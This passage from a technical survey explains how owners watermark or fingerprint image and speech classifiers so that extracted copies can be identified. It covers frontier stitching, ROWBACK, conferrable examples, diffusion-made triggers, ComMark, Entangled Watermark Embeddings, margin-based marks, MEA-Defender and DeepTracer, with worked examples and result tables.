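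The step lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.15 × 6 = 0.9. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so this sum can be large even if each weight is tiny. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, a step with ε = 0.03 lowers the score by about 0.92. This is why changes too small for a person to notice can change a model's answer.

### Transfer to copies and to independent models

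Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) note in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* that adversarial examples tend to work across models, even those with different architectures. One reason is that networks trained for the same task must separate the same classes, so their decision boundaries (where the answer changes from one class to another) often lie in similar places. An input just across one model's boundary may therefore be just across another's too.

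Such inputs are attractive as triggers because a copy has to learn the boundary to do the task well, and an input close to the boundary tests how well it has done so. This only partly guarantees that the copy will inherit the watermark, because the change to each picture may point in a direction in which ordinary pictures hardly vary. Ordinary queries then provide little information about the boundary in that direction, just as they left the second weight undetermined in the earlier linear example.

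Independent models have to learn the boundary too. Here are four models that all classify the original three-number input correctly:

| Model | Weights | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model | (2, −3, 1) | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Copy | (2, −2.9, 1) | 0.72 | −0.165 |
| Independent model 1 | (1.8, −2.5, 1.4) | 0.82 | −0.035 |
| Independent model 2 | (2.5, −1.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0.50 |

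The copy misclassifies the altered input, but so does one of the two independent models. An owner who treated this mistake as proof of copying would wrongly accuse that model's developer.

The owner can choose which answer counts as a match, and that choice decides which innocent models are at risk. It also decides what happens with adversarial training, in which a developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data to make a model harder to fool. Take a picture of a dog, altered so that the owner's model answers "cat":

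| Owner's chosen answer | An independent model matches if | Effect of adversarial training on its matches |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog", the correct class | the change fails to fool it | More matches |
| "Cat", the original mistake | the change fools it in the same way | Fewer matches |
| "Truck", an arbitrary class | it makes a different mistake | Probably little |

The published schemes make different choices here.

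### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer and colleagues choose the correct class. They start from the problem that neither obvious type of trigger works. Ordinary pictures with their correct labels identify nobody, since every good classifier gets them right, and training a model to misclassify pictures far from the boundary can damage its accuracy. Pictures near the boundary need only a small local change. The procedure, which they tested on MNIST digits, has four steps:

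1. The owner trains a model in the normal way and applies the fast gradient sign method to pictures that it classifies correctly.
2. The owner collects altered pictures that now fool the model ("true adversaries") and an equal number that don't ("false adversaries").
3. The owner gives every one of them its original, correct label.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model until it answers all of them correctly.

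The true adversaries move the boundary outwards in a few places, while the false ones keep it in place nearby so that the correction does not spread. A simple network lost 0.4% accuracy on average with 20 triggers and 0.8% with 100, and a recurrent network lost almost none.

To decide whether a suspect model carries the mark, Le Merrer and colleagues compare it with a hypothetical model that guesses each trigger's label by coin toss. They reason that only two classes are plausible close to the decision boundary. With n triggers, the probability that the guessing model makes exactly z errors is C(n, z)/2ⁿ, where C(n, z) is the number of ways to choose z triggers out of n. They accept the mark if the guessing model would have less than a 5% chance of doing at least as well as the suspect, which means fewer than 42 errors with 100 triggers, or fewer than 6 with 20.

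Real independent models don't guess at random. Half the triggers are false adversaries, which the owner's model classified correctly before it was marked. In a set of 100 triggers, a good independent model may well get all 50 false adversaries right. It then needs only 9 of the other 50 to reach 59 correct answers and be wrongly judged a copy. Le Merrer and colleagues tested unmarked networks and found false positives at step sizes of 0.025 and 0.1, but none at 0.5. They therefore suggest making the changes to the inputs large enough that unmarked models fail.

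That reply is weak if an independent developer uses adversarial training. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that embedding their mark resembles adversarial training, since both teach a model the correct answers to altered pictures. A developer who trains a model this way for safety unknowingly teaches it the owner's chosen answers. Larger steps help only while that developer's model still misclassifies the resulting pictures.

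The watermark usually survived changes to the stolen weights. Fine-tuning on 1,000 new adversarial examples removed an average of 18 to 37 of the 100 triggers, depending on the network. The ownership test still succeeded every time for two networks and 88% of the time for the third. But Le Merrer and colleagues assume that the thief has an exact copy of the model, and they leave extraction to future work.

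*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* reports that CIFAR-10 copies trained from scratch kept only 8% of a frontier-stitching mark. This may be partly because adversarial examples transfer between models. The owner designs the triggers to cross the usual decision boundary, then trains the marked model to classify them correctly. A copy that learns the usual boundary from the marked model's answers to ordinary inputs, without these corrections, would still misclassify the triggers and so lose the mark.

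### ROWBACK

ROWBACK comes from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, and NTU's *ROWBACK* page describes it as combining adversarial examples with backdoors. The patent application *Methods and Systems for Watermarking Neural Networks* (2023) details a scheme that fits this description. The owner draws training pictures evenly from all classes, alters them with the fast gradient sign method and records how the model misclassifies them. The owner then assigns each picture a random label other than its correct class and the class the model mistook it for. In a ten-class task, an altered picture of a dog that the model calls a cat could get any of the other eight labels.

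This labelling keeps the base rate low. An independent model answers "dog" if the change doesn't fool it and usually "cat" if it does, and neither answer matches the trigger's label. In the inventors' tests with 100 triggers, a model without the mark matched 4% of the labels on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, less than the 10% expected from random guesses. Adversarial training should not raise this rate much, since it pushes a model towards the correct class.

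ROWBACK also spreads the mark over the network. According to the patent application, ordinary backdoors sit mostly in the densely connected layers near the output, so a thief can remove them by retraining only those layers. The owner therefore tunes one layer at a time on the triggers, keeping the others fixed, and works through all the layers in every epoch. Tuning stops when trigger accuracy levels off or test accuracy begins to drop. The marked CIFAR-10 model gave all 100 triggers their chosen labels and was 91.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% without the mark.

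The patent application's "model extraction" test is misleadingly named, because the thief starts from the marked model. The thief generates synthetic images and uses them to retrain either one layer or all the densely connected ones. An ordinary mark fell to between 11% and 26%, while ROWBACK kept 94% to 99%. Since the retrained model still has most of the marked model's weights, these results apply to weight theft and don't show whether a mark would carry over to a network trained from scratch.

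To bring the mark below 50%, the inventors had to retrain all layers for about 35 epochs on 60% of the training data, compared with 80 epochs for the original training. They regard this as similar to the effort of training a new model, which makes it a good deterrent against a thief who hopes to save that effort. Spreading the mark over more layers doesn't protect against extraction, because a fresh network inherits none of them. The trigger labels are also arbitrary, so nothing in the model's ordinary answers would lead a copy to learn them. This arbitrary labelling keeps ROWBACK's base rate low, but it also means that fresh copies will probably retain the mark poorly, though this has not been tested directly.

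### Conferrable examples

The remaining choice is to keep the model's mistake as the expected answer, as Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021) do in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*. Their method is a fingerprint rather than a watermark, because the owner trains nothing into the model and instead searches for inputs on which its existing mistakes are distinctive. The model is therefore unchanged and loses no accuracy.

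An adversarial example is conferrable if it fools copies of the model but not independent models. To find such examples, the owner needs a collection of both. The owner extracts several copies, trains several independent models, and tries each candidate on all of them. A suitable score for a candidate x with the wrong class t is

score(x, t) = S(x, t) · (1 − R(x, t))

where S is the share of copies that answer t and R is the share of independent models that answer t. A candidate that fools 90% of the copies and 80% of the independent models scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. One that fools only 70% of the copies but 10% of the independent models scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the owner prefers it. Ordinary transfer would favour the first candidate. The product punishes an example that fails on either side, since a score near 1 requires S near 1 and R near 0.

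This addresses the problem of innocent models most directly, because the owner measures the base rate while choosing the triggers. An adversarially trained independent model is less of a danger here than in frontier stitching, because if it resists the change, it gives the correct class and doesn't match. But a copier could train the copy adversarially so that it avoids the expected mistakes and escapes detection.

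The selection depends on how well the owner's models represent those the trigger set will be tested on. An independent model with an unusual architecture or training method may make mistakes that none of the owner's reference models made, and a thief's copy may differ from the owner's practice copies. If the owner picks the best few of many thousands of candidates, some will have scored well by luck, so the owner should measure S and R again on models that played no part in the selection. Zhu and colleagues regard fingerprints of decision boundaries in general as easier to remove than watermarks and prone to false alarms. The risk of a false accusation is serious enough that a good score on the owner's own reference models shouldn't settle a dispute.

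### Hard pictures with correct answers

Zhu and colleagues return to correct labels, but they use a different kind of adversarial example and have a better answer to the base-rate problem. They chose correct labels partly for safety, because teaching a model deliberate errors makes it easier for attackers to fool. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they searched for a single change to at most 200 pixels (less than 0.5% of each picture) that would fool a model on many pictures. This attack succeeded 2.4% of the time on unmarked models, 67.1% on models marked with blends, and 2.5% on models with their own mark, so their mark added almost no risk.

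One option is to use unrestricted adversarial examples as triggers. An unrestricted example only has to show its class clearly to a person and fool the classifier. It need not be a slightly altered version of an existing picture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* finds the usual adversarial triggers easy to detect, so someone running a stolen copy could refuse to answer them. Unrestricted examples help with this weakness.

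A diffusion model produces the pictures. This is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. It starts from pure random noise, called the seed, and removes a little at each step until a new picture appears. With a class such as "dog" as an additional input, it produces dogs. Zhu and colleagues steer it towards pictures that are recognisably dogs but that the classifier gets wrong, at three points:

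- Before the denoising starts, they shift the seed so that the finished picture raises the classifier's loss. An exact calculation would have to follow the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes too much computation. They treat the effect of the seed on the finished picture as a constant, so they need only the classifier's own gradient. This mostly changes shape and composition.
- During denoising, they add a small push at every step, x ← x + ξ∇L(f(x), c), where L is the loss of the classifier f for the intended class c, and ξ sets the size of the push.
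- Once the picture is finished, they alternate further adversarial changes with denoising, which adjusts fine texture while keeping the picture realistic.

The owner then trains the marked model to classify these hard pictures correctly. The mark is therefore the model's unusual accuracy on them, and the owner doesn't have to teach it any deliberate errors.

A copy can be as accurate as the original and still differ from it on hard pictures, so getting this skill into a copy takes further work. Zhu and colleagues try to make the marked model a "friendly teacher" that other networks can imitate easily. They vary the trigger pictures from batch to batch and train the model to give similar probabilities when a random patch of a picture is missing. Both measures make the model's outputs change more smoothly around each picture, so its output for one picture is a better guide to its outputs for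 similar ones.

They also flatten the probabilities that the service returns. A model turns its raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so scores of 6, 2 and 1 become 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. If the owner first divides the scores by 3, they become about 69%, 18% and 13%. The top class is the same, but the other two now count for more in the copy's training. This works only if the service returns these probabilities, known as soft labels.

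For the ownership test, Zhu and colleagues generate a second set of pictures, the controls, in the same way as the triggers, choosing ones that the marked model still gets wrong after training. The score is a model's accuracy on the triggers minus its accuracy on the controls, so the marked model scores 100%. Subtracting the control accuracy is meant to avoid mistaking an independent, adversarially trained model for a copy. Such a model might get 90 of 100 triggers right, which would look like copying if only the triggers were tested. But if it is simply good at hard pictures, it should also get about 90% of the controls right and score near zero. A copy should share the marked model's errors on the controls as well as its accuracy on the triggers. In the experiments, unmarked models scored −1% on CIFAR-10, 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0% on Imagenette.

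Zhu and colleagues extracted copies with Knockoff Nets, using the owner's training images as queries and also, for two of the datasets, images from the other one:

| Marked model's task | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Triggers minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Its training images | 94.6% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Its training images | 79.1% | 83.0% |
| Imagenette | Its training images | 97.6% | 68.0% |
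| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 93.1% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 74.1% | 94.7% |

These results are strong, and unlike those for blends, they come from copies worth stealing. The marked CIFAR-10 model classified all of its training images correctly, so the mark must have passed to the copies through the probabilities rather than through wrong top answers. This doesn't contradict Shafieinejad and colleagues, whose copier saw only hard labels, but it leaves open how well the mark would survive that kind of copying.

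Retention was higher when the queries came from the other dataset. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separating the queries from the training data makes knowledge easier to transfer. A model's outputs on its training images stay close to the true labels, which any other good model would also give, but its outputs on unfamiliar images are more specific to that model. Hong and colleagues' results with backdoors are consistent with this.

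The mark also survived a change of architecture. Copies of a marked EfficientNetV2, a more modern network, scored 81.0% when they had the same architecture and 80.0% when they were ResNet-18 networks. Adversarial fine-tuning did more damage, reducing accuracy to 88.9% and the score to 55.7%, which is still far above the near-zero scores of unmarked models. One would expect this drop in score if the fine-tuned model had begun to get the controls right or had become less accurate on the triggers.

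The control set doesn't remove every risk to innocent developers. Subtracting the control score works if independent models score equally well on both sets. But the owner separates the sets according to what one marked model learned, and independent models trained on similar data might also score somewhat differently on the two sets. Before using the triggers, an owner could check for this by testing several strong independent models, including some trained adversarially and some trained on diffusion-generated images.

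### Compressed pictures

Yang, Zhou and colleagues presented a more recent alternative, ComMark, at a multimedia conference in June 2026. Its triggers are ordinary pictures with some fine detail removed by a process like JPEG compression, a change people can't see. The owner labels them all as one randomly chosen class and makes them 10% of the training data.

To make a trigger, the owner divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a coefficient F for its strength. The owner replaces it with

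F′ = round(F/Q) · Q

where Q is larger for finer patterns. If a coarse pattern has F = 37 and Q = 3.2, then 37/3.2 is about 11.6, which rounds to 12, and F′ is 38.4. The pattern survives almost unchanged. If a fine pattern has F = 7 and Q = 19.8, the quotient rounds to zero and the pattern disappears. The owner then converts the block back into pixels. Because this affects the whole picture, a thief can't remove the trigger by cropping a corner.

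Models without the mark put 9.5% of the triggers into the chosen class on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, about what chance would predict. These models mostly recognise what is in the picture, so the matches probably come from pictures that belonged to the chosen class. Adversarial training would not particularly lead an independent model to associate compression with that class.

In CIFAR-10 copies extracted with soft labels, retention was 94.5% when the queries resembled the owner's data and 98.9% when they came from CIFAR-100. With hard labels, it was 84.6% and 94.5%. The mark may survive because ordinary pictures vary in fine detail. A smooth picture already partly resembles a compressed one, so the model's answer to it may carry a little of the mark. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also train the model to represent the triggers much as it represents ordinary pictures of the chosen class, which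 should increase the overlap.

The copies were poor, however. With soft labels, the two CIFAR-10 copies were 62.7% and 72.3% accurate, compared with 88.1% for the marked model. They were more accurate than the copies from the blended mark in the same experiment, but a serious copier would do better still, and a good copy may keep a different share of the mark. On traffic signs, the soft-label copy made with substitute pictures kept 100% of the mark but was only 4.7% accurate, and a broken network could again produce that result.

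Pictures are also compressed for ordinary reasons, which can set off the trigger by accident. Yang, Zhou and colleagues reduce this false triggering by adding correctly labelled pictures with other common alterations to the training data. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of pictures compressed as WebP (another common format) that landed in the owner's class from 28.0% to 19.0%, still about twice the chance rate. But the trigger is close to ordinary JPEG compression at a quality setting of 90, and many photographs reach a classifier as JPEGs. If a customer's pictures have been through similar compression at the resolution the model uses, the marked model could put them all into the owner's secret class. Accuracy on uncompressed test pictures would not reveal this problem, so an owner should test the model with real customer files before release.

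## Making the mark share features with the task

Besides choosing good triggers, an owner can change the training so that the model recognises triggers by the features it uses for ordinary inputs. A copy trained to do the task then has to learn those features too, so it should treat the triggers much as the marked model does. Later papers usually use three schemes of this kind as baselines: Entangled Watermark Embeddings, margin-based watermarking and MEA-Defender.

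### Why shared features carry a mark

Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, explain the idea with a picture of a horse that has the colour of a dog. The model's owner labels the picture "dog". If the model learns this label from the colour, its predictions for real dogs of that colour depend on the same feature. A copy trained on those predictions learns to treat the colour as evidence for a dog, so it also labels the horse "dog".

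They explain this with a linear classifier. Each class has one typical feature, and a picture is a mixture of these features. The trigger might be 0.2 parts dog and 0.8 parts horse. The model's score for each class depends only on that class's feature, so the trigger's dog score comes entirely from a feature that real dogs also have.

The argument leaves out a step, because with equal weights the trigger scores 0.2 for dog and 0.8 for horse, and the model still answers "horse". Training has to make the dog feature count for more. Suppose it raises that weight from 1 to 5:

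| Picture | Dog and horse features | Unmarked model | Marked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.2, 0.8 | Horse, 65% | Dog, 55% |
| Typical dog | 1, 0 | Dog, 73% | Dog, 99% |
| Typical horse | 0.1, 0.9 | Horse, 69% | Horse, 60% |
| Unusual horse | 0.18, 0.82 | Horse, 65% | Dog, 52% |

A copier who sees soft labels can learn the new weight from typical dogs and horses, since the marked model is more confident about the dogs and less confident about the horses. With hard labels, the copier can learn it only from the unusual horse, which the marked model gets wrong. The owner in this example therefore gives up some accuracy on ordinary pictures that resemble the trigger, and such a mark should survive soft-label copying better than hard-label copying.

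### Entangled Watermark Embeddings: classes and trigger

Jia and colleagues designed Entangled Watermark Embeddings (EWE) to stop a network from splitting into one part for the task and another for the mark. They had seen this split both in an example they constructed and in trained networks.

The owner first picks a source class, whose pictures will become triggers, and a target class, the label the marked model should give them. The source pictures can come from the task's own data or from a related collection, such as the handwritten digits that Jia and colleagues used for a clothing classifier. The two classes should differ enough in meaning that an unmarked model would hardly ever confuse them.

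The owner then adds a small patch, such as a white square, to each source picture. A badly chosen patch can raise the base rate. For example, a horizontal bar across the top of a "1" makes it look like a "7", so if 7 is the target class, many unmarked models will give the owner's answer. The owner calculates how strongly each part of the picture affects the entanglement loss described below, and puts the patch where the effect is greatest.

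An optional step adjusts the triggers with the fast gradient sign method, a technique for making adversarial examples. Some adjustments make a separate, unmarked model less likely to classify the triggers as the target class, which keeps the base rate low. Others make the network's internal representations of the triggers more similar to those of target-class pictures. Jia and colleagues use more of the first kind so that the triggers stay clearly different from the target class.

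### The soft nearest neighbour loss

To measure how far a network mixes triggers with target-class pictures, EWE uses the soft nearest neighbour loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, developed this version of it to study how networks arrange classes internally. For a batch of N inputs it is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( Σ_same exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_all exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) )

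Here xᵢ is the list of neuron activities that input i produces at one layer, and ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² is the squared distance between two such lists. The upper sum runs over the other inputs j in the same group as i, and the lower sum runs over every input k except i. EWE has two groups, the triggers and the ordinary pictures of the target class. The temperature T sets how quickly an input's influence fades with distance.

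The fraction is the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour of input i belongs to i's own group, where closer inputs are more likely to be chosen. When the groups are far apart, this probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. As the groups mix, the probability falls and the loss rises.

Take a layer with a single neuron, two triggers and two target-class pictures:

| Arrangement | Triggers at | Target pictures at | Loss, T = 1 | Loss, T = 10 |
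|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| All in one place | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Alternating | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3.38 | 1.20 |

For the trigger at 0 in the separate arrangement, with T = 1, the other trigger contributes e⁻¹ = 0.368 and the two target pictures contribute a negligible e⁻⁹ and e⁻¹⁶. The probability that its neighbour is a trigger is therefore 99.97%. In the alternating arrangement, the nearest picture belongs to the target class and contributes 0.368, while the other trigger contributes only e⁻⁴ = 0.018. The probability drops to 4.7%, which has a negative logarithm of 3.05. The average negative logarithm over all four points is 3.38.

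Raising the loss moves each trigger closer to target-class pictures and away from the other triggers. A higher temperature gives distant points more influence, which narrows the gap between the arrangements.

Giving the triggers the target class's label does not by itself make them share features with that class. Frosst and colleagues point out that a network can separate its classes perfectly even when one class occupies several distant clusters. Jia and colleagues found that on MNIST, a network with an ordinary mark gave the triggers the target label, but the triggers formed a separate cluster. With EWE, they overlapped with the target class.

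### The combined loss and the batches

The owner subtracts the entanglement from the usual training loss:

L = L_CE − κ · Σₗ SNNLₗ

L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the right labels. The sum runs over the layers l, each with its own temperature, and κ sets the weight given to entanglement. Because the entanglement term has a minus sign, training the model to lower L raises the entanglement.

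With the numbers above, one layer and κ = 1, suppose the cross-entropy is 0.05 while the groups are separate. The total is then 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If mixing the groups raises the cross-entropy to 0.50, the total falls to 0.50 − 3.38 = −2.88, so training favours mixing them even though the model classifies worse. With κ = 0.1, the total is 0.048 for separate groups and 0.162 for mixed ones, so training keeps them apart.

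The owner alternates between two kinds of batch:

1. For r batches, the model trains on ordinary data with κ = 0, so only classification counts.
2. For one batch, it trains on triggers and target-class pictures together, all with the target label and with κ above zero.
3. The owner adjusts the temperatures by gradient descent and returns to the first step, until the loss stops improving.

Jia and colleagues computed the loss at only a few layers, such as the last three blocks of a residual network. After marking, triggers and ordinary inputs activated more similar sets of neurons, and the similarity grew with κ.

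### How much of the mark reached the copies

Jia and colleagues tested EWE under the same conditions as their ordinary mark. The copier knows the owner's architecture and uses the owner's training inputs as queries. They again subtracted an unmarked model's rate from the trigger figures, and the ± figures show the variation between runs.

| Task | Accuracy of marked model | Change from ordinary mark (points) | Triggers: marked model | Triggers: copy |
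|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | −0.1 | 99.9% | 65.7% ± 10.9 |
| Fashion MNIST | 90.3% | −0.2 | 87.8% | 58.1% ± 13.0 |
| Speech Commands | 97.5% | −0.6 | 96.5% | 41.7% ± 22.4 |
| Fashion MNIST, residual network | 88.3% | −3.3 | 94.2% | 24.6% ± 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 85.4% | −0.4 | 25.7% | 18.7% ± 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | 53.9% | −0.3 | 67.9% | 21.6% ± 9.8 |

Copies kept 38% of this mark on average, compared with 6% of the ordinary one. Retention varied from model to model, which matters because an owner releases only one. On Speech Commands, a retention of 20% would not be unusual.

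The two CIFAR results are low for different reasons. On CIFAR-10, most of the mark was missing before anyone copied the model. The marked model gave the chosen answer on only a quarter of the triggers, and the copy kept nearly three quarters of that. On CIFAR-100, embedding worked much better, but the copy kept less than a third of the mark.

Jia and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. A "1" with a white square shares almost no features with a "9", and residual connections carry that difference to later layers, so the representations of the two stay separate. Raising κ to overcome this can make the model confuse ordinary pictures of the source and target classes. Deep convolutional networks without residual connections could still entangle the triggers. For residual networks, the team took source pictures from another dataset,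 such as house numbers for CIFAR, because confusing those with the target class does less damage to the model's performance on the task.

Jia and colleagues also found that marked models fell further below unmarked ones in accuracy as the number of CIFAR-100 classes increased. They suspect that with more clusters in the network's internal space, it is harder to bring two arbitrary ones together without disturbing the rest. They leave larger tasks as an open problem.

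### Margin-based watermarking

*Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary photographs without patches as triggers. The method takes 100 photographs from outside the training data and gives each a random wrong label. An unmarked model classifies the photographs correctly, so in the paper's tests it matched 0% of these labels.

If the owner simply trains the model on these labels, it memorises each trigger as an isolated exception close to the decision boundary. In one test of this approach, a CIFAR-10 copy kept none of the mark. Kim and colleagues therefore train the model to give the chosen label to a whole neighbourhood around each trigger. A copy's boundary never matches the original's exactly, but a small difference doesn't change the trigger's label if the trigger is well inside that region.

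The training loss is

L = L_task + λ · average over triggers of max ℓ(h(x + δ), y′), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where h is the model, x a trigger, y′ its chosen label, ℓ the classification loss and δ a small change to the picture. The maximum stands for the change that does the most harm to the chosen answer. To find it, the owner starts from the unchanged trigger and takes five steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 1/255 of the full brightness range in the direction that raises the loss, and the total change may not exceed 5/255, or about 0.02. The owner then trains the model to give y′ for the altered trigger as well.

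The three-input model from the discussion of adversarial examples, with weights (2, −3, 1), shows the effect. It answers A when its score is positive, and changing each input by 0.02 can lower the score by up to 0.12. A trigger whose chosen answer is A passes an ordinary test with a score of 0.05, but the worst such change lowers the score to −0.07, so training continues until the score is above 0.12. If a copy's slightly different weights then lower the trigger's score by 0.07, the copy still answers A, whereas it would have given the wrong answer if training had stopped at 0.05.

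Kim and colleagues copied their marked models by querying them with the owner's training images. In the last row, the copier also trained on the true labels, which counteract the mark.

| Copying method | CIFAR-10: copy's accuracy | CIFAR-10: retention | CIFAR-100: copy's accuracy | CIFAR-100: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 91.2% | 82.0% | 67.7% | 70.7% |
| Hard labels | 91.9% | 51.3% | 70.7% | 40.0% |
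| Soft labels and true labels | 93.1% | 72.7% | 70.2% | 62.7% |

The copies were more accurate than the marked models, which reached only 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on CIFAR-100. Another CIFAR-10 model, trained on its triggers without the margin, reached 93.1%. The mark thus seems to lower accuracy for the owner's customers by about five percentage points, while the thief's copy recovers most of that loss.

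The hard-label result also implies that the marked model misclassified some of its training images, since correct hard labels contain no information about a mark. The margin changes the model's answers for some ordinary pictures near each trigger, as in the example of the unusual horse.

About 40% of the margin itself passed to the soft-label copies. Retention rose to 98.3% when the copier imitated the marked model more closely by also training the copy to agree with it on slightly altered versions of each query. Using a different architecture for the copy reduced retention to 32.0%, even though the copy was 86.0% accurate. Retention also depends on the choice of queries. When Li and colleagues gave the copier a separate half of the training data instead of the owner's half, retention on CIFAR-10 was 46% with soft labels and 10% with hard ones.

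### Choosing triggers that already look like the target

Random labels make the margin method's task hard, since a frog labelled "truck" may have nothing in common with trucks. Li and colleagues choose pictures that already resemble another class. They train an unmarked model, find the training pictures on which the runner-up class scores closest to the correct one, and relabel each with that runner-up class. They then add α‖f(x) − f̄‖ to the loss to pull each relabelled picture's internal features f(x) towards the average f̄ of its new class.

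When the separate half of the data was used as queries, the CIFAR-10 copies kept 74% of this mark with soft labels and 56% with hard labels. The choice of pictures mattered most. Soft-label retention fell to 12% with randomly chosen pictures and to 32% with well-chosen pictures that had random labels.

But an unmarked model may make the same mistake on such ambiguous pictures, and the p-values reported by Li and colleagues suggest that this happened often. A p-value here is the probability of seeing so large a difference from an unmarked model by chance. In the version without the extra term, a hard-label copy matched 37 of the 100 triggers, but the p-value was about 0.1, which is consistent with an unmarked model matching roughly a quarter of them. At a similar retention of 46%, the margin method's triggers gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, which is far stronger evidence. Resemblance to the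 target class raises both retention and the rate at which unmarked models match the triggers, so the 74% overstates how much the owner gains.

### MEA-Defender

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds each trigger from two source classes. Its standard CIFAR-10 example pastes part of a car into the right half of an aeroplane picture and labels the result "bird". Everything in the trigger comes from the task, so a copier's queries contain the trigger's features if they include cars and aeroplanes. Ordinary pictures rarely show this exact combination, so honest users are unlikely to set off the mark by accident.

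The loss has three parts:

L = α₁ L_utility + α₂ L_wm + α₃ L_eva

- The utility loss L_utility is the ordinary training loss on the task.
- The watermark loss L_wm = β₁ L_com + β₂ L_ver combines two aims. L_ver is low when the model answers "bird" for the triggers. L_com is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output for a trigger and its output for an aeroplane, plus the same for a car, so it is low when the trigger's output resembles theirs.
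- The evasion loss L_eva is low when the model answers "aeroplane" or "car" for pictures that combine the two classes in some other way.

L_com and L_ver conflict because an output cannot give full probability to both bird and aeroplane. An output of 40% bird, 30% aeroplane and 30% car would be a compromise: the owner's answer, bird, is the most likely class, but the source classes together hold 60% of the probability.

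Lv and colleagues found that fixed weights did not balance the losses well, so they recalculate the weights during training. Their method chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible, which keeps a loss with a large gradient from dominating the others. Suppose two losses have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Equal weights give (1.5, 0.5), and a small step lowers the first loss nine times as fast as the second. The shortest combination uses the weights 0.1 and 0.9 and gives (0.3, 0.9), which lowers both losses at the same rate.

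Lv and colleagues copied the marked models with up to three extraction methods per task, all with soft labels:

| Task | Accuracy of marked model | Accuracy of copies | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.8% | 89.4–89.6% | 71–86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.2–81.7% | 84–98% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 99.7% | 99.3–99.7% | 59–96% |
| News topics | 88.2% | 89.6% | 73% |
| Spoken commands | 82.2% | 82.1% | 68% |

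The face results suggest that this approach can work even with many classes, a condition that hampered EWE, although the face model started from a pretrained network and was almost perfectly accurate. Copies that used other architectures on CIFAR-10 kept 55% to 75% of the mark. A copy made with queries from a general photograph collection was 76.3% accurate and kept 98% of the mark.

The best evidence for the design comes from an experiment that removed parts of the loss. With L_ver alone, the marked model gave the chosen answer on 81% of the triggers, but a copy did so on only 27%. Adding L_com raised these rates to 100% and 76%. Most of the retention therefore depended on making the outputs resemble those of the source classes, and pasting task pictures together was not enough. The evasion loss also worked as intended, reducing the marked model's "bird" answers on other car and aeroplane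 combinations from 52% to 5%.

The same coupling may cause mistakes on the source classes. If the model must give similar outputs for aeroplanes and for triggers that it classifies as birds, it may classify some real aeroplanes as birds too. This would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that most of such a mark reached copies through the marked model's mistakes on ordinary pictures. Lv and colleagues report that their mark does not survive copying with hard labels, which they attribute to hard labels carrying less information about the decision boundary.

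### Four source classes

*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to widen the overlap without bringing the classes together. Its trigger is a two-by-two grid of shrunken pictures from four classes. To cover a broad range of the task's features, it averages an unmarked model's features for each class, sorts these averages into four clusters and picks the class nearest the centre of each cluster. The target is the class to which the unmarked model gives the lowest probability for such grids, which keeps the base rate low.

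Their coupling loss has two terms. The first pulls every picture, trigger or not, towards the centre of its labelled class in the network's last layer. The second pushes a picture away from the centre of any other class that is closer than a set distance. This second term directly counteracts the blurring of classes, and EWE has no equivalent.

The marked CIFAR-10 model was 85.6% accurate, and an unmarked one 85.3%. In a test of the method's separate parts, copies kept 82% of the mark with the trigger grids and an ordinary classification loss, and 95% with both coupling terms added, so most of the retention came from the choice of triggers. Unmarked models matched only 0.07% of the triggers. The copies were only about 76% accurate, so these figures do not show how much of the mark a more accurate copy would keep.

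All of these schemes except EWE's variant with outside pictures relabel pictures from the task itself. Xiao and colleagues argue that this lets an attacker remove the mark by disturbing the decision boundary, and propose combining several outside classes into a new class instead.

### Entanglement against class separation

Adding the mark is difficult for the owner because the classifier has to keep the source and target classes apart while treating altered source pictures like target pictures. The more features the mark and the task share, the harder it is to change one without changing the other.

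Jia and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying κ. With κ near 10, accuracy was close to that of an unmarked model and copies kept about 40% of the mark. At much larger values, retention approached 100%, but accuracy fell steeply. In Li and colleagues' scheme, adding the feature term raised CIFAR-10 retention from 52% to 74% and lowered the marked model's accuracy from 91.7% to 87.9%. On ImageNet, the same term changed neither figure much, so the size of the trade-off depends on the task.

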